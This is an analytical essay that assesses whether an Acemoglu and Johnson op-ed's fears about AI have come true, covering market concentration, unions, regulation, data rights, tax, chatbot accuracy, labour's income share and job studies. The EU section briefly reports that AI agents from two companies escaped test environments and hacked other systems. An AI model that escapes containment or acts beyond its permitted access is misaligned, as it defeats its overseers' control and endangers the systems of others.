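Cowen asked why the number wasn't 95%, and suggested that users would get most of the gains, as they had with electricity and antibiotics. Acemoglu pointed to the huge valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic and to the rivalry between the United States and China. He thought neither made much sense unless the winner could take most of the market. He also thought the method itself was centralising, because developers put all the data they can get into one general model. He would prefer many specialised models trained on high-quality data, and he saw more of those in China.

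The valuation in Anthropic's share sale, four months after the interview, suggests that investors still expect model makers to earn a lot, though a lead of a few months seems a weak basis for a lasting monopoly. The 30% also covers two different outcomes. The op-ed would have been wrong about concentration if thousands of application companies shared the profits, but would only have named the wrong companies if Nvidia collected them.

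### Unions and elections

Unions, which Acemoglu and Johnson credited with much of the nineteenth-century correction, have not recovered in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 20.1% of employees were union members in 1983, 10.0% in 2023 and 9.9% in 2024. In the private sector, the 2024 figure was 5.9%.

Strong unions have won limits on AI. Hollywood's screenwriters were on strike when the op-ed appeared, and the contract they won that September barred studios from requiring writers to use AI or from treating its output as source material that reduces a writer's credit. This is a good example of countervailing power, but an unusual one, because most office workers whose tasks a chatbot can do have no union.

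AI companies and their investors have put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterms. It wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour more AI regulation. This spending is consistent with the op-ed's remark that members of Congress feared losing donors. But the companies disagree, so a candidate who angers one of them may attract money from another.

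### Governments

Federal policy since June 2023 has mostly supported the op-ed's view that the government is a weak check on AI companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left states free to act. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court.

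California's September 2025 law requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law is aimed at catastrophic accidents and misuse, and it doesn't restrict market dominance or the replacement of workers.

Antitrust law has had more effect on Alphabet. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he barred it from making exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. He refused to make it sell the Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

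The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors may be useful, but a voluntary promise is weak evidence that a government can make companies do something against their will.

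The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. If Anthropic matched its third-quarter revenue in every quarter of a year, 3% would be about $2 billion. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such research. The outcome will show better than the text of the law whether the EU can act as a countervailing power.

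### Data, privacy and tax

The op-ed's first remedy was to give individuals ownership of the data used to build AI. Congress has not done this, but copyright holders have sued and obtained part of what it was meant to achieve. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore compensates authors for the piracy, and a company that buys one copy of each book may owe them nothing more for training on it.

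The settlement equals 0.1% of Anthropic's valuation at its share sale. Large publishers have done better by selling licences. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. People whose emails or forum posts were used to train a model have no comparable claim. Lawsuits and licences also have not given people a say in what companies build, which is the other aim of data ownership.

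Privacy legislation has also made little progress in Congress. A bipartisan bill stalled in June 2024 when a House committee cancelled its vote, though many states have their own privacy laws. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss staff. The EU has gone further in restricting worker surveillance. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

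US tax policy has moved away from what Acemoglu and Johnson wanted. The federal corporate rate has been a flat 21% since 2018. A July 2025 law permanently allowed businesses to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. A profitable company that spends $1 billion on servers can now cut that year's federal tax bill by $210 million, where it would once have spread the deduction over several years. Wages have always been deductible at once, but they also incur payroll taxes, which servers do not. The law widens the tax advantage of machines over workers that Acemoglu complained about in his Senate testimony.

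### Chatbots as a source of information

Chatbots and search engines now often link to their sources, which could ease the op-ed's worry about people accepting a single answer. But few people seem to open the links. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The summaries may not have caused that whole difference, because Google may show them mainly for simple questions that need no further reading, but this is a weaker explanation for the 1%.

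Readers who don't check AI answers would have missed many mistakes. In a study published in October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers, most often with the sourcing, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may well make fewer errors. Better accuracy would make it more reasonable to trust a single answer, but it would also give whoever controls that answer more influence. Pictures have also become harder to check. Epoch AI found that American adults correctly identified AI-generated images from early Midjourney models 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

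## Have wages, jobs and inequality moved the way the op-ed feared?

Workers' share of US income has fallen to a record low since the op-ed appeared, as Acemoglu and Johnson feared. But it has been falling since about 2001. The clearest sign of harm from AI so far is fewer jobs for young people in certain occupations, and studies have found little effect on pay.

### Labour's falling share

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, all the income earned from production in the country. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half in records going back to 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The share had been 51% in the first quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal columnist's calculation cited in WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate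 profits soar* (2026).

A separate official measure of the labor share covers nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate for the self-employed. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares this with 63.9% in early 2000. The 11-point drop is approximate because the older figure comes from a 2017 article and the bureau revises its past data.

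Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In that quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, while unit labour costs, the pay that goes into each unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7% (Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026)). The quarterly figures imply that hourly pay grew at an annual rate of about 2.9%, slower than productivity even before adjusting for inflation.

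Real pay has still risen since the op-ed. By the bureau's figures, average hourly earnings rose about 1% after inflation in each year from 2023 to 2025. The gains had stopped by the second quarter of 2026. Compensation rose 2.6% that quarter, but oil-driven inflation made this a "flat to slight contraction" in real terms, according to Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, quoted in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). So far, American workers as a group have received a smaller share of a larger total, a milder outcome than the impoverishment Marx predicted.

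### Is AI responsible?

The labour share stayed around 63% through the late twentieth century. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve says it began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026)), two decades before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed the fall on the rise of a few "superstar" firms and bigger mark-ups over cost, among other causes.

After the pandemic the share dropped again, to 1.6 percentage points below its earlier level. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that this drop resembled the declines after earlier recessions. In 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024, the whole decline in wages' share of output came from declines within industries, rather than from business moving towards industries that spend little on labour.

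If AI took over workers' tasks, the labour share would fall, but weaker unions or higher mark-ups would also lower it. It is more useful to look at which industries saw a decline. "It looks like across all industries the labor share is coming down," Richard Audoly, one of the four, said in an S&P Global article (2026). A chatbot should affect software firms and call centres long before restaurants, so a decline everywhere at once suggests another cause.

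Daco attributes this to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. If he is right, generative AI has played little part so far, but that doesn't refute Acemoglu and Johnson's general theory, because they blame ordinary automation for the earlier decline.

The New York Fed's industry data end in 2024, before the sharpest drop in labour's share. But a loss of 1.4 points of national income in two quarters is very fast for the spread of a new technology. Corporate profits jumped 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and a surge in oil prices can raise profits and cut labour's share without any change in how people work. The AI building boom doesn't explain the productivity figures. Net imports of the large computers used in AI servers reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server raises investment and imports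 by the same amount, and imports are subtracted from GDP, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP until the server does useful work.

Some critics think the decline in labour's share of income is exaggerated. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* calls the alarm "vastly misleading". In the July 2026 interview for Conversations with Tyler, Cowen said that labour's share had slipped only from 62% to 60% after adjusting for pay in company stock. He also cited a French study, with data up to 2019, that found automation had not reduced labour's share. Acemoglu, who had not seen that study, replied that his own papers and another 20 or 30 show automation reducing labour's share within firms or industries. He conceded that the national picture is more complicated because business also moves between firms.

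### The gap between low and high earners

When the op-ed appeared, low-paid Americans were catching up with better-paid ones. Restaurants, shops and warehouses had struggled to find staff after the pandemic. The Atlanta Fed's wage tracker, which follows the same people from one year to the next, showed pay growth for the lowest-paid quarter of workers peaking at about 7.5% a year in late 2022. By mid-2025 it had slowed to 3.7%, while pay for the best-paid quarter was growing by 4.7%.

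The gap is therefore widening again, as Acemoglu and Johnson predicted in their December 2023 article for the International Monetary Fund. But AI is a less likely cause than weaker competition among employers for waiters and warehouse workers, whose work chatbots can barely do.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The study closest to the op-ed's fears is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do. In the November 2025 version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment was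 almost 20% below its late-2022 peak.

Two of their other results match Acemoglu and Johnson's argument. The losses appeared where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, not where they use it as an assistant. Employers also adjusted by employing fewer young people, with little change in their pay.

Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people began to cut back. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues accounted for this by comparing jobs exposed to AI with unexposed jobs in the same firm, since a bad year for the whole firm should affect both. The result also held when they left out technology companies. But a firm may have stopped hiring junior programmers for other reasons, and the decline began in late 2022, before most employers had done much with generative AI. I think the result is a serious warning sign, but not proof that AI caused the decline.

 

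Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard found a similar result with different data, the online career histories of workers at about 285,000 US firms. Firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff afterwards than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

### Studies that found little change

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and customer-support staff, and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, its users earned no more and worked no less than expected from earlier trends, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

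This may be because there was little gain to share. Users saved about 3% of their working time, and only 3–7% of that gain reached their pay. Even at the top of that range, a worker's earnings would rise by about 0.2%.

In October 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University measured how far the mix of occupations across the whole US job market had shifted in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The mix had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and part of the shift began before ChatGPT existed.

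These results can all be true. Suppose young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of American workers. A 16% fall in their employment would affect about 0.3% of all jobs, too few to stand out in the Yale figures. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, so it could miss losses like the American ones, which fell on people whom firms never hired. Danish unions also negotiate much of the country's pay, which slows any change in wages. Finally, researchers measure exposure differently, and hardly anybody may use a chatbot in a job whose tasks it could do in theory.

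Who gains from AI may also depend on experience. In a February 2026 article, the Dallas Fed economist J. Scott Davis reported that average weekly wages in computer systems design had risen 16.7% since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, although the industry had lost jobs. Davis suggested that AI replaces the textbook knowledge that beginners bring and complements what people learn on the job. But some of the rise could reflect a change in who is employed, since a firm that stops hiring beginners will have a higher average wage even if nobody gets a raise.

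### Narrower gaps between users

Within a single job, AI can help the weakest workers most. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could ignore. In the version published in 2025, agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. Beginners and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did about as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't.

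Acemoglu accepts this evidence. In his slides for the World Bank, *Not All Is Well with AI* (Acemoglu 2026), he listed the study as an example of AI that complements people, though he called the overall results of such research mixed.

But the study measured the output of people who had the job. If each agent does 15% more work per hour, 87 agents can do the work of 100. If customers don't ask for more help, the company can leave 13 posts empty. The remaining 87 agents will look more equal, but the comparison will leave out the 13 people the company didn't hire. Experienced workers' pay may also fall, as with the aircraft mechanics whose AI adviser helps beginners compete with them.

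That loss of jobs had not become obvious by August 2026. Acemoglu said in an interview that month that customer-service employment had barely changed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*).

### How Acemoglu forecast a small gain

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, the output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. His method uses a standard result in economics. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, for example, the whole economy gains 5% of 10%, or 0.5%.

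He took four numbers from other people's research or official statistics:

- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy.
- Using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- It would cut labour costs in those tasks by 27%, an average from experiments such as the customer-support study.
- Labour is only a little over half the cost of a task, so the total saving is about 14.4%.

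Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to less than 0.53%, the figure Smith quotes, because the experiments had tested easy tasks with clear right answers. He expected AI to save less on harder ones, such as diagnosing an unusual illness. In June 2026 he still estimated roughly 0.55%, with a 1–1.5% rise in GDP (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

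The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to build a costly system for each use. Using a language model should be profitable more often, because one subscription covers many tasks. Doubling both the share of profitable tasks and the saving on each would quadruple the result, to about 2.6%.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's method ignores the most important channel, AI that speeds up research itself. Cheaper support calls raise the level of output once, but faster research could raise the growth rate year after year. Acemoglu's figure is best read as a low estimate of what AI saves on existing work.

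### The dispute with *The Economist*

On 17 August 2026 *The Economist* published an article that called Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing" in its headline and attacked the 2024 forecast, the data behind his Nobel-winning work on colonial institutions, and *Power and Progress*. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had also criticised the forecast, and Acemoglu conceded that he had missed "agentic AI", systems that carry out long tasks by themselves (Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*).

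Acemoglu wrote on X that the article "feels like a hit piece". Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) reports that he called it hostile, weak and in bad faith in a letter to the magazine. The article had relied partly on anonymous economists who gave their opinions over drinks, and Acemoglu asked whether the magazine would print a letter reporting that, after a few drinks, most people told him the magazine was no longer worth a subscription.

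Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* argued that the magazine was punishing Acemoglu for siding with workers, but also found his proposals too vague. Smith thought most of the criticisms were justified but didn't discredit Acemoglu as a researcher, since other leading economists' work has similar faults. Whether the forecast was too low doesn't depend on the magazine's motives or manners.

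A month earlier, in July, Acemoglu had already told Cowen that he would now use different numbers and would revise his expectations on that question up "a little bit, but not radically". Cowen suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as he thought the computer boom of the late 1990s had. That would add about 5% over ten years, nearly ten times the 2024 estimate. Acemoglu said he wished it were so, but he expected modest average growth between 2024 and 2034, with one or two very rapid years, as in the decades of computer investment before 2008.

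### Can the gains be small and the harm large?

If workers' share of national income falls, a small productivity gain offsets little of their loss. Suppose national income is 100 and workers get 53. If AI raises income by 0.7% and cuts their share to 50%, they get about 50.4, a loss of 5%. If it raises income by 10% and cuts their share to 50%, they get 55, which is more than before. So the more Acemoglu raises his productivity estimate, the further workers' share has to fall before they lose as a group.

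Anyone who is pessimistic about both productivity and wages therefore has to expect so-so automation on a large scale. A gain of 0.66% could come from AI taking over a third of all tasks and saving 2% on each, which would displace a great many people for very little gain in productivity. But Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would affect fewer than one task in twenty and save 14% on each. He concluded that AI would probably increase inequality less than earlier automation had, because its effects would be spread more evenly across groups of workers, though he still expected income from capital to grow relative to income from labour. His best-known forecast about AI thus gives only limited support to the op-ed's fears about wages.
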